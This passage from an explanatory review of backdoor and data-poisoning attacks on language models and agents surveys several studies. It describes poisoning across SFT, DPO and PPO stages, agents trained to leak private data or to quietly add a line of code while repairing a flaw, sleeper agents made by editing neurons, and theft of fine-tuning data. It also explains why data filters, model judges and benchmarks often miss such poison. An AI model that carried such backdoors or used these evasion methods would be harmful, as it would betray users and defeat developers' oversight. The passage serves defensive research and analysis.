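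| SFT data | Compliance after SFT | After clean preference training | After poisoned preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1% | Under 0.01% | 7% |
| Poisoned | 90% | 2% | 98.5% |

Either attack alone leaves compliance at 7% or less, but together they raise it to 98.5%. A preference attack strong enough to raise the log-odds by 9 wouldn't need the SFT poison. Compliance would reach about 99% even with clean SFT data, much as it did with DPO poison at the 2% rate.

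Sanderson and colleagues call the combination "additive" with DPO and "complementary" with PPO, because poisoning the reward model alone never succeeded. On this account, the difference could be only a matter of strength. Real training also stops before it reaches the best solution, so the formula explains the pattern but can't be used to predict the rates.

Another reason PPO depends on SFT poison is that it can reinforce only the compliant answers that the model itself writes. Sanderson and colleagues reused the poisoned preference prompts in PPO, so the trigger did appear there. In the earlier example with the trigger in 5% of the PPO prompts, a model that seldom complied produced about 106 compliant answers for PPO to reinforce. A model that complied 90% of the time from the start would produce about 1,900.

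In the experiments, poisoning 2% of the SFT data and 5% of the reward-model data together largely succeeded on the larger models. The smallest Qwen3 showed no effect, even when the reward-model poison rose to 10%. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to a minimum capacity that a model needs to retain the backdoor. They label one set of successful PPO results with the smallest model's name, but those results presumably come from a larger one.

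When the attacker also poisoned 5% of the preference data, poisoning just 0.5% of Llama's SFT data, or about 23 examples, was enough to clearly lower a clean reward model's scores for harmful answers to triggered prompts. More SFT poison made the answers more harmful even where the success rate was similar. The success rate doesn't capture this difference because it counts any agreement to help, including a reply with no actual instructions.

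### A clean stage between two poisoned ones

The order of the clean and poisoned stages mattered a great deal in the three-stage pipeline. When Llama went through poisoned SFT, clean DPO and then PPO with a poisoned reward model, the clean stage largely suppressed the backdoor and PPO could not restore it. When the attacker poisoned DPO and the reward model instead, the backdoor lasted through PPO. Poisoning all three stages also produced a strong attack. Qwen3-8B behaved the same way.

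The formula may explain this. If PPO starts from the model that clean DPO produced, the triggered compliance rate in the example above begins at 2% rather than 90%, so a push of 2 would raise it only to 14%.

The paper also claims that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Sanderson and colleagues infer this from the high success rates when both stages contain poison. But the models in those runs never went through clean preference training, so the backdoor was never deactivated first. In the three-stage run, the backdoor did go through a clean stage, and the later poison failed to bring it back.

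A trace of the SFT poison could still remain. In the example, compliance after clean preference training is 2% with poisoned SFT data and under 0.01% without it. A later push of 6 would raise these to 90% and only 1%. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports a similar pattern in classifiers. Defences appeared to remove the backdoors, but a few passes over poisoned examples restored them. The same treatment left the attack success rate low in a model that had never been poisoned. The 5% reward-model poison may have been too weak a push for Llama.

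Nor would a clean DPO stage filter out every payload, since the command-running backdoors of Hu and colleagues passed through one almost unchanged.

### Rivals who choose different triggers

In the combined attacks, the poison in each stage trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. This setup fits one attacker with access to two datasets, or two attackers who have agreed on a plan, because attackers working independently would almost never pick the same secret phrase.

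Sanderson and colleagues therefore also tested two attackers with different triggers. One poisoned 1% of the SFT data, and the other poisoned either 1% of the DPO data or 3% of the reward model's training data. A clean reward model scored Llama's answers to harmful requests, giving lower scores to more harmful answers. In the DPO pipeline, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's. When a prompt contained both triggers, the scores closely matched those for the DPO trigger alone. In the PPO pipeline, the SFT attacker's trigger had no measurable effect, and the reward-model attacker's had almost none.

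They conclude that the later stage dominates. However, the DPO attacker also had far more poison, about 425 pairs against 45 SFT examples, so the test doesn't separate the effect of acting later from that of using more poison. Each combination of triggers had only 100 test prompts. The evidence is stronger that rivals with separate triggers didn't get the benefit that partners with a shared trigger did, though the lower reward-model rate may explain part of this in the PPO pipeline.

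Several backdoors can coexist within a single stage. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on data containing three triggers, each in 150 examples. Each trigger worked about as well as in a model trained on that trigger alone, within roughly 2 percentage points. All three triggers had the same payload, a wrong label, so their payloads did not conflict.

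Similar triggers even strengthened one another. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained a model on one two-word trigger, the first word alone worked 43% of the time. Adding triggers that the model represented similarly raised this to 71%. This also makes an attack harder to hide, since users are more likely to type part of a trigger by accident than the whole of it.

Older experiments outside language models found more conflict. *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (2021) reports that the average success rate fell linearly as more independent attackers poisoned the same dataset. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) tested up to ten independent attackers and found that triggers could coexist or interfere.

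*Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) studied what happens when many parties jointly train one model and some plant backdoors. On two simple image datasets, the backdoors became less effective as more attackers joined, and on a third they became more effective. On a fourth, both the backdoors' effectiveness and the model's ordinary accuracy fell significantly, which none of the attackers wanted.

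### Groups that pull in different directions

Research on *algorithmic collective action* is more informative about attackers whose goals differ. It covers groups of users who coordinate changes to their own data to steer a system, such as fans who rate an artist highly so that a service recommends the artist to others. The groups need not be malicious, but they change training data much as poisoners do.

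In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) had two groups try to steer a small language model that matched CVs to occupations. Members of each group inserted a chosen character into their CVs at regular intervals and relabelled the CVs with a chosen occupation. A group that succeeded almost 100% of the time alone could succeed only about 25% of the time when the other group was active.

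Some of these clashes were accidents. In one test, the groups used different characters and wanted different occupations, but the model's tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads, treated the two unfamiliar characters as identical. One group then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. Llama 3 and Qwen3 break unfamiliar characters into bytes, which should prevent this collision, though the results on similar triggers show that models can confuse distinct signals in other ways.

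Karan and colleagues also tested a film recommender. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other, as did two that demoted different films. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even when their members had very different tastes.

Poor coordination within a group can do similar damage. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) tested groups in which some members inserted the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong places. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group making up 0.25% of users, with 10% of its members making mistakes, did better than a group making up 0.5%, with 40% making mistakes. The larger group had more members following the plan correctly (0.3% of users against 0.225%), so the mistakes themselves must have done harm. An attacker who recruits many loosely organised helpers could have the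 same problem.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, express the contest between groups as a race. Consider one kind of input to a classifier. Leaving out allowances for sampling error and imperfect training, group $c$ is guaranteed to get its chosen label there if

$$\alpha_c\,p_c \;>\; \sum_{d\neq c}\alpha_d\,\Delta_d \;+\; \alpha_0\,\Delta_0$$

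Here $\alpha_c$ is group $c$'s share of the training data, and $p_c$ is the share of its examples that contain this input. $\Delta_d$ measures how much more group $d$'s data support a rival label for this input than $c$'s label. It is negative for an ally, zero for a group whose data don't contain this input and positive for an opponent. The last term measures the same difference for everyone outside the groups.

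Suppose the clean data contain 200 balanced answers about a politician, and two attackers who have never communicated each add 150 hostile ones. The balanced answers would outnumber either attacker's contribution alone, but the combined hostile answers outnumber them 300 to 200. If one attacker adds 150 flattering answers instead, the balanced answers remain the most common kind. A language model that samples its answers would give all three kinds some of the time, so the result would be less clear-cut than with a classifier.

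This suggests that whether independent attackers help each other depends partly on their goals, a difference that doesn't show up in the experiments with triggers. Independent backdoor attackers rarely help each other, because each trains the model to respond to a different secret trigger. People who want to manipulate beliefs can reinforce each other's poison without coordinating, since the topic is public and many of them may want the same slant. A developer who estimated the danger from one such attacker could underestimate the total.

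Battiloro and colleagues also point out that planting a response to a rare input is easier than erasing a common association. This matches the effect of clean data in SFT. Degrading a model's general performance resembles erasing thousands of common associations at once.

### If a backdoor attacker meets a degrading one

None of these experiments put a backdoor attacker in the same pipeline as one who wants to degrade the model generally. Sanderson and colleagues tested two rival attackers, but both wanted the model to comply with harmful requests. Karan and colleagues describe a group that wants a system to do badly at everything, but they didn't test one. We can therefore only infer from other results how the two goals would interact.

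The two attackers would probably compete very little for the same prompts. One puts bad answers on ordinary prompts and the other on prompts with a trigger, so in the race above each adds almost nothing to the other's total. The backdoor should still need about the same number of examples.

Degrading the model might still damage the payload. A model that has become worse at writing can easily produce gibberish when triggered, but it may fail to write a working program or coherent instructions. An attacker who degrades the model could therefore spoil a backdoor with a complex payload while leaving a denial-of-service backdoor intact.

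An attacker who wants to affect every user might help a backdoor attacker by accident. If the first attacker poisons SFT data to weaken refusals in general, the model will also comply more often with requests that contain the second attacker's trigger. If the second attacker has poisoned the reward model, PPO would then have more of this compliance to reinforce. The backdoor attacker would benefit only as long as the developer didn't notice the weaker refusals.

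One attacker could expose another mainly by causing damage that the developer notices. Suppose that a backdoor works in 90% of the models that a developer keeps, but a second attacker's poisoning visibly lowers test scores and makes the developer discard 60% of training runs. The backdoor then reaches users in only 36% of runs, which is 90% of the 40% that the developer keeps. A backdoor attacker therefore shares the developer's interest in keeping careless poisoners out of the data.

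But a visible attack could also help hide a backdoor. If the developer traces the falling scores to one bad dataset, removes it and sees the scores recover, they may stop looking. A backdoor in another dataset would survive the clean-up, and any small side effects it had would be harder to spot during the larger decline. The developer is more likely to find the backdoor if both attackers used the same source.

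Two attackers' backdoors could make each other more vulnerable even if their poisoned data came from different places. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) starts from the idea that jailbreak backdoors with different triggers may share the internal mechanism that switches the model from refusal to compliance. If so, a defender could plant a harmless backdoor of this kind and use it to disrupt an unknown one. By the same logic, a developer who found and removed one jailbreak backdoor might also weaken a rival attacker's without knowing it existed.

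Whether this would work across different payloads is less clear. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) argues that backdoors with different behaviours share internal features that a single detector can use. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests the question directly by training models with eight backdoors, including ones that change language, tone and letter case, then removing one at a time and measuring the effect on the rest. General degradation has no trigger and does not switch between two modes of behaviour, so removing a backdoor probably wouldn't help repair it.

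## What changes when the goal is to make an agent act or to steal data?

Most of the payloads so far have been bad text, which usually does harm only if someone believes or uses it. An agent can do harm without anyone reading its output. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a coding agent runs the code it writes, so bad text in its output leads directly to actions on the victim's machine. That paper is about poisoned *skills*, packages of instructions that an agent loads as it works, but a malicious command learned in training would have the same effect. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that a backdoor can also affect an agent's plans, tool use and stored memory.

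The attacker may need only one successful action. If a chatbot writes gibberish, the user can ask again, but retraining the model won't recover a password that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

The agent can also serve the attacker while finishing its visible task normally. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher trained several models to repair security flaws in code. They did only that on ordinary projects, but when they correctly repaired a flaw in Linux kernel code, they also added one extra line, which was harmless in this demonstration. A developer who checked only that the flaw was gone would have accepted the work. The models recognised the kernel from its file paths and coding style, so there was no secret phrase to search for.

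### Three ways to poison an agent

Agents learn largely from *traces*, records of what an agent saw at each step and what it did next. Developers often let a strong "teacher" model produce the traces and then train a smaller model on them. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways for an attacker to interfere:

- **Poisoned data.** The attacker contributes traces in which the agent sees a trigger and then takes a malicious action.
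- **Poisoned weights.** The attacker publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- **A poisoned environment.** The attacker controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses, and hides an instruction in it. The teacher obeys, and the trace of its obedience goes into the training data. This attacker never touches the dataset.

In every case, the attack aimed to make the agent send private information, such as a customer's details or the user's objective, to the attacker's server. The researchers used two public tests. In τ-Bench, the agent works in customer service and uses tools to look up and change orders or bookings. In WebArena-Lite, it carries out 165 tasks in a web browser. The ASR is the share of tasks in which the agent sent the data to the attacker's address.

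| Way in | Test | Poison | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Customer service | 100 examples added to about 4,000 | 97.1% |
| Data | Web | 454 examples added to about 45,000 | 99.1% |
| Weights | Customer service | 50% of the data behind the published model | Over 90% after clean fine-tuning |
| Weights | Web | 25% of the data behind the published model | 100% after clean fine-tuning |
| Environment | Customer service | 200 examples among 4,000 | 100% |
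| Environment | Web | 1,242 examples among 54,000 | 91.7% |

These attacks needed about as much poison as SFT backdoors with text payloads, but the threshold was sharp. In the customer-service test, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave an ASR of 1.02%, and 100 gave 97.1%. In the web test, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. Boisvert and colleagues kept the amount of clean data fixed in each test, so these figures can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters.

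Model size made a difference only for the smallest model. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The trigger's wording mattered more. At a 5% poison rate on web tasks, a natural-sounding trigger worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random identifiers of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time. In *PoisonBench*, by contrast, phrases that looked out of place worked best. The random trigger may be hard for a model to pick out on web pages because they already contain many meaningless identifiers. Raising the poison rate to 25% increased the random trigger's success rate to 59.0%, but the agent's success rate on ordinary web tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%.

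### Ordinary performance and later training

At lower poison rates, agents trained on poisoned data did about as well on ordinary tasks as cleanly trained ones. Agents trained on traces from a poisoned environment improved from 22.6% to 43.8% in customer service and from 0.6% to 16.3% on the web, compared with the same model before any fine-tuning. Clean traces would presumably have brought much the same gain, so a developer who compared a poisoned agent with a cleanly trained one would have little reason to prefer either. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a summary from the company behind the research, therefore overstates the danger a little when it warns that a developer might choose the compromised model because it looks better.

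The result for poisoned environments, where the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, is also harder to interpret because the smaller model already obeyed that instruction before training, 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on the web. Training raised these rates to 100% and 91.7%. Some of the increase could come from the model becoming a better agent in general, particularly on the web, where it could hardly complete a task before.

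The backdoors in published weights survived clean training far better than those in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, whose attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to between 7% and 20%. In the web tests, the ASR stayed at 100% even after training on the original training set with the poison removed. In customer service, the backdoors may have survived because the clean data was too different from the test, since only 70 of the 1,000 to 5,000 examples concerned the airline tasks being tested. The very high poison rates behind these models may also have made the backdoors unusually strong. A publisher who trains the model can easily poison a quarter of its data, which an outsider could hardly do.

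Boisvert and colleagues used only SFT. They predicted that reinforcement learning that rewards only task completion would not remove such backdoors, because a backdoored agent still completes its task.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) tests backdoors in three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Pi) and reports how often the agent attempts the malicious call separately from how often the whole attack works. This distinction matters much more for actions than for text, because a command with one wrong character may do nothing. An action payload therefore requires more precision from the model than a text payload such as an insult, which still works with a spelling mistake.

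### Why the action is hard to recognise

A request for bomb-making instructions looks harmful by itself, but a tool call that sends data to a server may be what the user wanted. Boisvert and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to judge whether each agent's actions were malicious. It caught every triggered action in the web test with no false alarms, but in the customer-service test it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless cases. Agents in the customer-service test routinely handle addresses and payment details, so a malicious transfer of personal data is hard to distinguish from a legitimate one.

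Screening the training data has a related weakness, because a filter has to leave fewer poisoned examples than the attack needs. The best filter for the poisoned web environment caught 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned examples, which would leave more than 370. In the test of poisoned data, 225 examples had some effect and 454 made the attack almost certain. In customer service, the best filter would leave 158 of 200 poisoned examples, more than the 100 that gave an attack success rate of 97.1%. That filter also flagged about half of the clean data.

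### Coding agents and published models

Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how attackers can use the same supply chain to hijack coding agents through poisoned datasets and poisoned *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of a model's weights. This can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer.

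An attacker who controls the weights may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes earlier work in which the company's researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. Microsoft also found that frontier agents can spot the unusual edits. Data poisoning is therefore most useful to attackers who can reach a dataset or a web page but not the model.

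Criminals have already tried a simpler method than data poisoning, which is to tamper with a model's chat template, the small script that formats every prompt before the model reads it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) covers five models altered this way, which people had downloaded 2,428 times by November 27. Three of them, with 482 downloads in total, instruct coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user types a common phrase. Anyone can open the template and read that instruction, whereas a backdoor learned in training is stored only in the model's weights.

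### How a low success rate adds up

The 80 poisoned examples that gave an ASR of 1.02% look like a failed attack. They might still be enough for an attacker with many potential victims. As with the 32 attempts in the command-running attack of Hu and colleagues, the chance of at least one success in $n$ triggered uses is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance that any one use succeeds. The expected number of successes is $np$. With $p = 0.0102$:

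| Triggered uses | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.7% | 0.1 |
| 68 | 50% | 0.7 |
| 300 | 95% | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 10.2 |

If a thousand people each trigger a backdoor once, and each has a 1% chance of losing data, the attacker will almost certainly steal data from at least one of them.

This calculation assumes that every use has the same chance of success and that the uses are independent. Real successes may cluster on certain requests, as Hu and colleagues found, so the formula fits many users with varied requests better than one user with a fixed routine. In the extreme case, the backdoor always works on 1.02% of tasks and never on the others. A person who repeats one randomly chosen task 300 times then has a 1.02% chance of harm, rather than the 95% the formula gives.

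The formula also counts only the uses in which the trigger appears. If it appears in one task in a thousand, the attacker needs about 68,000 tasks for an even chance of success. The expected total also assumes that nobody intervenes, but a victim who notices the first theft may alert others.

The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn from a small test. Boisvert and colleagues ran 115 customer-service tasks three times each, for 345 trials. If the trials were independent, seeing no successes would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 0.9%. So the 40 poisoned examples that appeared to do nothing could have planted a backdoor that works about once in 120 triggered uses.

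### Stealing the data that a developer adds later

Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model leak its prompt, the text it is currently processing. A model may also have memorised text from its training, and a developer's private fine-tuning data can be far more valuable than a prompt. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed how the publisher of an open model could steal this data.

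The publisher trains the model to respond to a special instruction by repeating, word for word, a user query from its training data. The instruction specifies the query's first word. At this point, the backdoor can reveal only queries that the publisher already has. A developer then downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and makes it available to the public. The publisher sends the special instruction to the fine-tuned model as an ordinary user and collects queries from the developer's data.

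The theft depends on how the developer calculates the loss. Many developers train only on the answers, but some widely used open-source tools also train on the queries by default. The loss for an example with query $x$ and answer $y$ is then

$$-\log \pi(x) - \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

The first term trains the model to predict the query itself, which encourages it to memorise what users asked. The second is the usual SFT loss. The backdoor lets the attacker extract the memorised queries through the normal chat interface. Zhang, Sun and colleagues call the loss on queries the foundation of the attack, so training only on answers should remove much of the danger.

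Researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on private sets of 5,000 examples. Under realistic conditions, they recovered up to 76.3% of the queries exactly, or about 3,800. When they assumed that the attacker knew every opening word in the private data, they recovered 94.9% from the largest model. An attacker without this knowledge could still guess most opening words, because a few words begin most requests. The 50 most common opening words in public datasets covered 88.5% of one private set and 96.4% of the other.

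The attacker gets only the queries, but these may be harder to replace than the answers. Anyone can get good answers from a strong model, but a company's collection of real customer questions may exist nowhere else. The theft takes many requests. The researchers sampled 2,000 replies for each opening word, or as many as 100,000 for 50 words, so a developer who limited or reviewed unusual traffic might notice.

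### Clean training as the attacker's supply

Clean training doesn't help the other backdoors and may remove them, but in this attack it supplies the data that the attacker wants. The special instruction stays the same, while the text it retrieves depends on what the model learned most recently. More than 99% of the private queries were absent from the publisher's training data, so the model was not just reproducing text from that earlier training.

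A measurement by Zhang, Sun and colleagues helps explain this. For queries with one common opening word, they compared the model's replies to the special instruction with its learned distribution of queries. The KL divergence between the two was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it. The backdoor seems to connect the model's replies to its general memory of what users ask, which fine-tuning refreshes.

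Training for more passes over the clean data, the obvious defence, can increase the theft because the model memorises the queries better. The attack also survived later safety training.

Another defence is to ask the model in ordinary words for its training queries and check whether it reproduces suspiciously many. On one model with 7 billion parameters, this recovered 26.7% of the queries if the model had a backdoor and 4.6% if it did not. But when the publisher used a nonsense phrase as the trigger, the ordinary request recovered only 6.2%, close to the clean model's rate, while the trigger itself still recovered 35.9%. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the model can reveal about any one example, reduced the leak but often made the model substantially less useful. Ordinary benchmarks did not expose the backdoor, since backdoored models scored about as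 well as normal ones or slightly better.

### Compared with jailbreaking

An attacker who uses a jailbreak backdoor normally types the trigger and can try again if the model refuses. The victim usually sets off an agent backdoor without knowing it, and the attacker may not get another chance with that person.

| Goal | Who sets it off | Reliability the attacker needs | Harm from one success | Who bears the harm |
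|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The attacker | Low, if retries are cheap | A harmful answer, which someone must then use | Mostly third parties |
| Malicious action by an agent | Usually the victim | Low with many possible victims, high for a particular one | Lost data or control of a machine | The user, their employer or their customers |
| Theft of fine-tuning data | The attacker | Low per request, since the attacker can send many | One private query | The developer and anyone whose words are in the data |

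The harm from a single jailbreak varies widely. Most harmful answers add little to what a search engine would provide, but one that helped someone build a weapon could be worse than any stolen password. An agent's malicious action does harm more immediately, because no one has to read an answer and decide to act on it. The harm can also spread if the agent writes configuration files that a company later installs on its servers. The harm from stealing training data grows with the amount recovered. A competitor gains almost nothing from ten queries, but 3,800 would be most of the collection.

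Safety training also protects less directly against these two goals than against jailbreaking. Its examples of refusal would do little to discourage an agent from making an ordinary-looking call to a server, or a fine-tuned model from repeating a customer's question about invoices.

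## Which goals can be detected, in the data or in the finished model?

A developer can look for poison in the training data, in the finished model's answers, and in the model's weights and internal activity. The attacker's goal affects the chance of finding it in each place, partly because the goal determines how much poison there is.

Suppose a developer reads 100 random examples from an SFT set of about 50,000. If an attacker has made 10% of the answers wrong to degrade the model, the sample should contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 38,000. If a backdoor attacker has added 250 examples, the chance that the sample contains at least one is only 39%. The developer must also recognise a bad example, and how easy that is depends on the payload.

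### Filters on the data

Automatic filters can check the whole dataset. One common kind scores each example by its perplexity, which is high when a trusted model assigns the text a low probability, and discards the highest-scoring examples.

Gibberish should therefore be the easiest payload to filter out. The nearest test is in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied tools that website owners use against the programs that collect AI training text. One kind, the crawler tarpit, traps them in an endless maze of generated pages that make little sense. Filters for pretraining text let through only 16.4% of this output, but a trivial formatting change raised the figure to 91.9%. The filters had mostly reacted to the text's form rather than its lack of meaning.

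Perplexity filters do badly against fluent poison. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for harmless ones, so a filter would tend to discard harmless answers first. In *Thought-Transfer*, a threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned reasoning traces also removed 18% of the clean ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes backdoors hidden in data advertised as raising benchmark scores. A filter allowed to discard up to 5% of the clean examples caught 2.8% of the poison in one set and none of the poison whose trigger was based on meaning. Deleting examples at random would have worked about as well or better. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) reports a similar failure against poison that makes a model reproduce copyrighted text.

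At those rates, a filter on the dataset above would flag about 7 of the 250 poisoned examples, along with 2,500 clean ones.

Wrong answers can also look normal. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected text and code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberate errors to data-collecting programs. Three researchers checked 322 of its documents and found errors in 68%. A public code-cleaning pipeline passed 93.6% of the code, close to the 95.0% it passed for unfiltered code from GitHub. The faulty code was almost always syntactically valid, and the pipeline did not check whether code was correct. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured only what passes the filters, so their results don't show that training on this material would make a model worse. The pipelines they tested prepare text for pretraining, and filters for post-training data may differ.

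Toxicity filters use a classifier to find insulting, violent or dangerous text. They should work well against planted harmful answers, because the answers are harmful whether or not the prompt contains a trigger. The filter has to judge answers rather than prompts, since good safety data pairs harmful requests with refusals. In preference data, flipping a label can make a harmful rejected answer the preferred one, and a filter on preferred answers could catch this. It would miss flips meant only to make the model's answers longer, because the newly preferred answers contain nothing toxic.

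Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. A common method estimates how much two documents overlap:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the sets of short word sequences in the two documents. If two poisoned examples have 200 sequences each and share only the ten that contain the trigger and payload, $J$ is 10/390, or less than 3%, and both stay in the dataset. Deduplication is a bigger obstacle when attackers repeat the same material, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues probably did when they planted false claims in pretraining text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that only 55 of the 179 pages a web archive had stored from one home-made tarpit were distinct, compared with 509 of 525 pages from two tools that generate fresh text.

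### Review by another model

Unlike simpler filters, a language model can read for meaning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a language model acting as a judge and a check for unusual word frequencies both stop standard attacks, whose poison mentions its subject openly. They then tested poison that gave a model a favourable view of a country, religion or politician without visibly mentioning it. None of 11 defences consistently stopped this attack, even when the judge had a full description of it or another model rewrote every answer. A classifier trained to tell clean data from four kinds of poison was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

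However, most of these datasets contained only poisoned examples, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with twice as many of each. The idealised learner predicts this for a goal without a trigger. An outsider who controls a small part of a dataset would therefore gain much less.

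Data theft is also hard for a reviewer to spot. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test that mixed 100 examples of data-stealing poison into 5,040 harmless mathematics examples. The researchers searched for it with three anomaly detectors and a model judge that rated each example on criteria including safety and privacy. Most configurations caught none of the poison.

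Language models used as reviewers also struggle to spot plain errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six models to mark the faulty documents from Poison Fountain. The models' agreement with the human verdict ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three researchers' agreement with one another was 0.92. Careful human review can therefore expose this kind of poison, but few developers could afford it for millions of examples.

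### Screening by loss or influence

A developer can also start training and look for examples that are hard to learn. BenchDoor tested this after two passes through the poisoned data, ranking examples from highest to lowest by the loss on their answers. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random poisoned example ranks above a random clean one, was 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000 on three tasks, where guessing would give 0.5. Poisoned examples almost always ranked below clean ones because the model had learned their answers more easily.

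Removing the examples with the *lowest* losses would therefore have worked well in this test. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which end of the ranking contains the poison, and more varied payloads could be at neither end.

Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. If $q$ is the output and $z_i$ is a training example, the score is

$$I(z_i,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

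The formula multiplies the gradients of the loss on $q$ and on $z_i$, using $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, to correct for the curvature of the loss. A large positive score means training on $z_i$ made $q$ more likely.

The developer needs an example of the bad output to calculate this score. If the attack causes general degradation, every new mistake on a test can serve as $q$, but if it plants a secret backdoor, the developer has never seen the payload. Even a known behaviour can be hard to trace. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports that standard influence functions did poorly at finding toxic training data for a small model. Removing up to 10% of the data, chosen by influence, lowered toxicity by at most 10%. The paper notes that toxicity takes many forms, which no single query can represent.

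### The smallest drop a benchmark can reveal

After training, developers test the model on benchmarks, where general degradation should show up if it is large enough. Suppose that the new model and a trusted older one answer the same $n$ questions. Let $b$ be the share that only the older model gets right and $c$ the share that only the new one gets right. The score has fallen by $b-c$. If the two models are really equally good, the standard error of that difference is about

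$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n}}$$

If the models disagree in this way on 10% of 1,000 questions, the standard error is one percentage point, and chance could easily explain a drop of up to about two points (1.96 standard errors). The true drop must be about 2.8 standard errors for the measured drop to have an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold. The last column of the table applies this to a goal that affects only one topic, which makes up 2% of the questions.

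| Questions | Drop that chance could explain | True drop found four times in five | Fall needed on the one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | Impossible (over 100 points) |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | Impossible (over 100 points) |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | 44 points |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 14 points |

On a test of 1,000 questions, a small general decline such as Zhu and Kang's 1.5 points would often go unnoticed, but larger drops would be clear. For the attack on one topic, a separate score for that topic would make a 44-point fall obvious, even with only 200 questions.

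This method cannot practically detect a secret trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million and the model always fails on those prompts, distinguishing the drop in performance from chance would take hundreds of billions of questions.

Two clean training runs can also produce models with different scores, which adds noise beyond sampling error. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a clean counterpart for each type of backdoored model in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 poisoned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The attackers' four goals were to make a model comply with harmful requests, adopt a negative tone, classify harmful prompts as safe, and be hostile towards one named person. In most models, 10% of the training data was poisoned.

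The poisoned models' average score on four ordinary benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of the clean counterpart's. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%. They fell when the attacker's goal was harmful compliance but rose when it was a negative tone or hostility towards one person. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning, but a developer without a clean model for comparison would struggle to spot them, and might well take a higher score as an improvement.

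Refusal tests were more directly useful because some backdoors also worked without their trigger. The strongest jailbreak backdoor in the 12-billion-parameter model succeeded on 79% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it. An ordinary safety test would flag that model but would not reveal the trigger.

### Guessing the trigger

A defender can also try possible triggers one by one and watch for a change in behaviour. For each model, Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts, which takes around 3.6 million answers. They added the real trigger to the candidates, so the test measured whether the trigger would stand out, not whether a defender would think of it. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Searching every pair of those tokens would mean testing about 576 million candidates.

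Three other methods used the model's gradients to construct a suspicious input. None ever found the trigger; they produced general jailbreaks instead.

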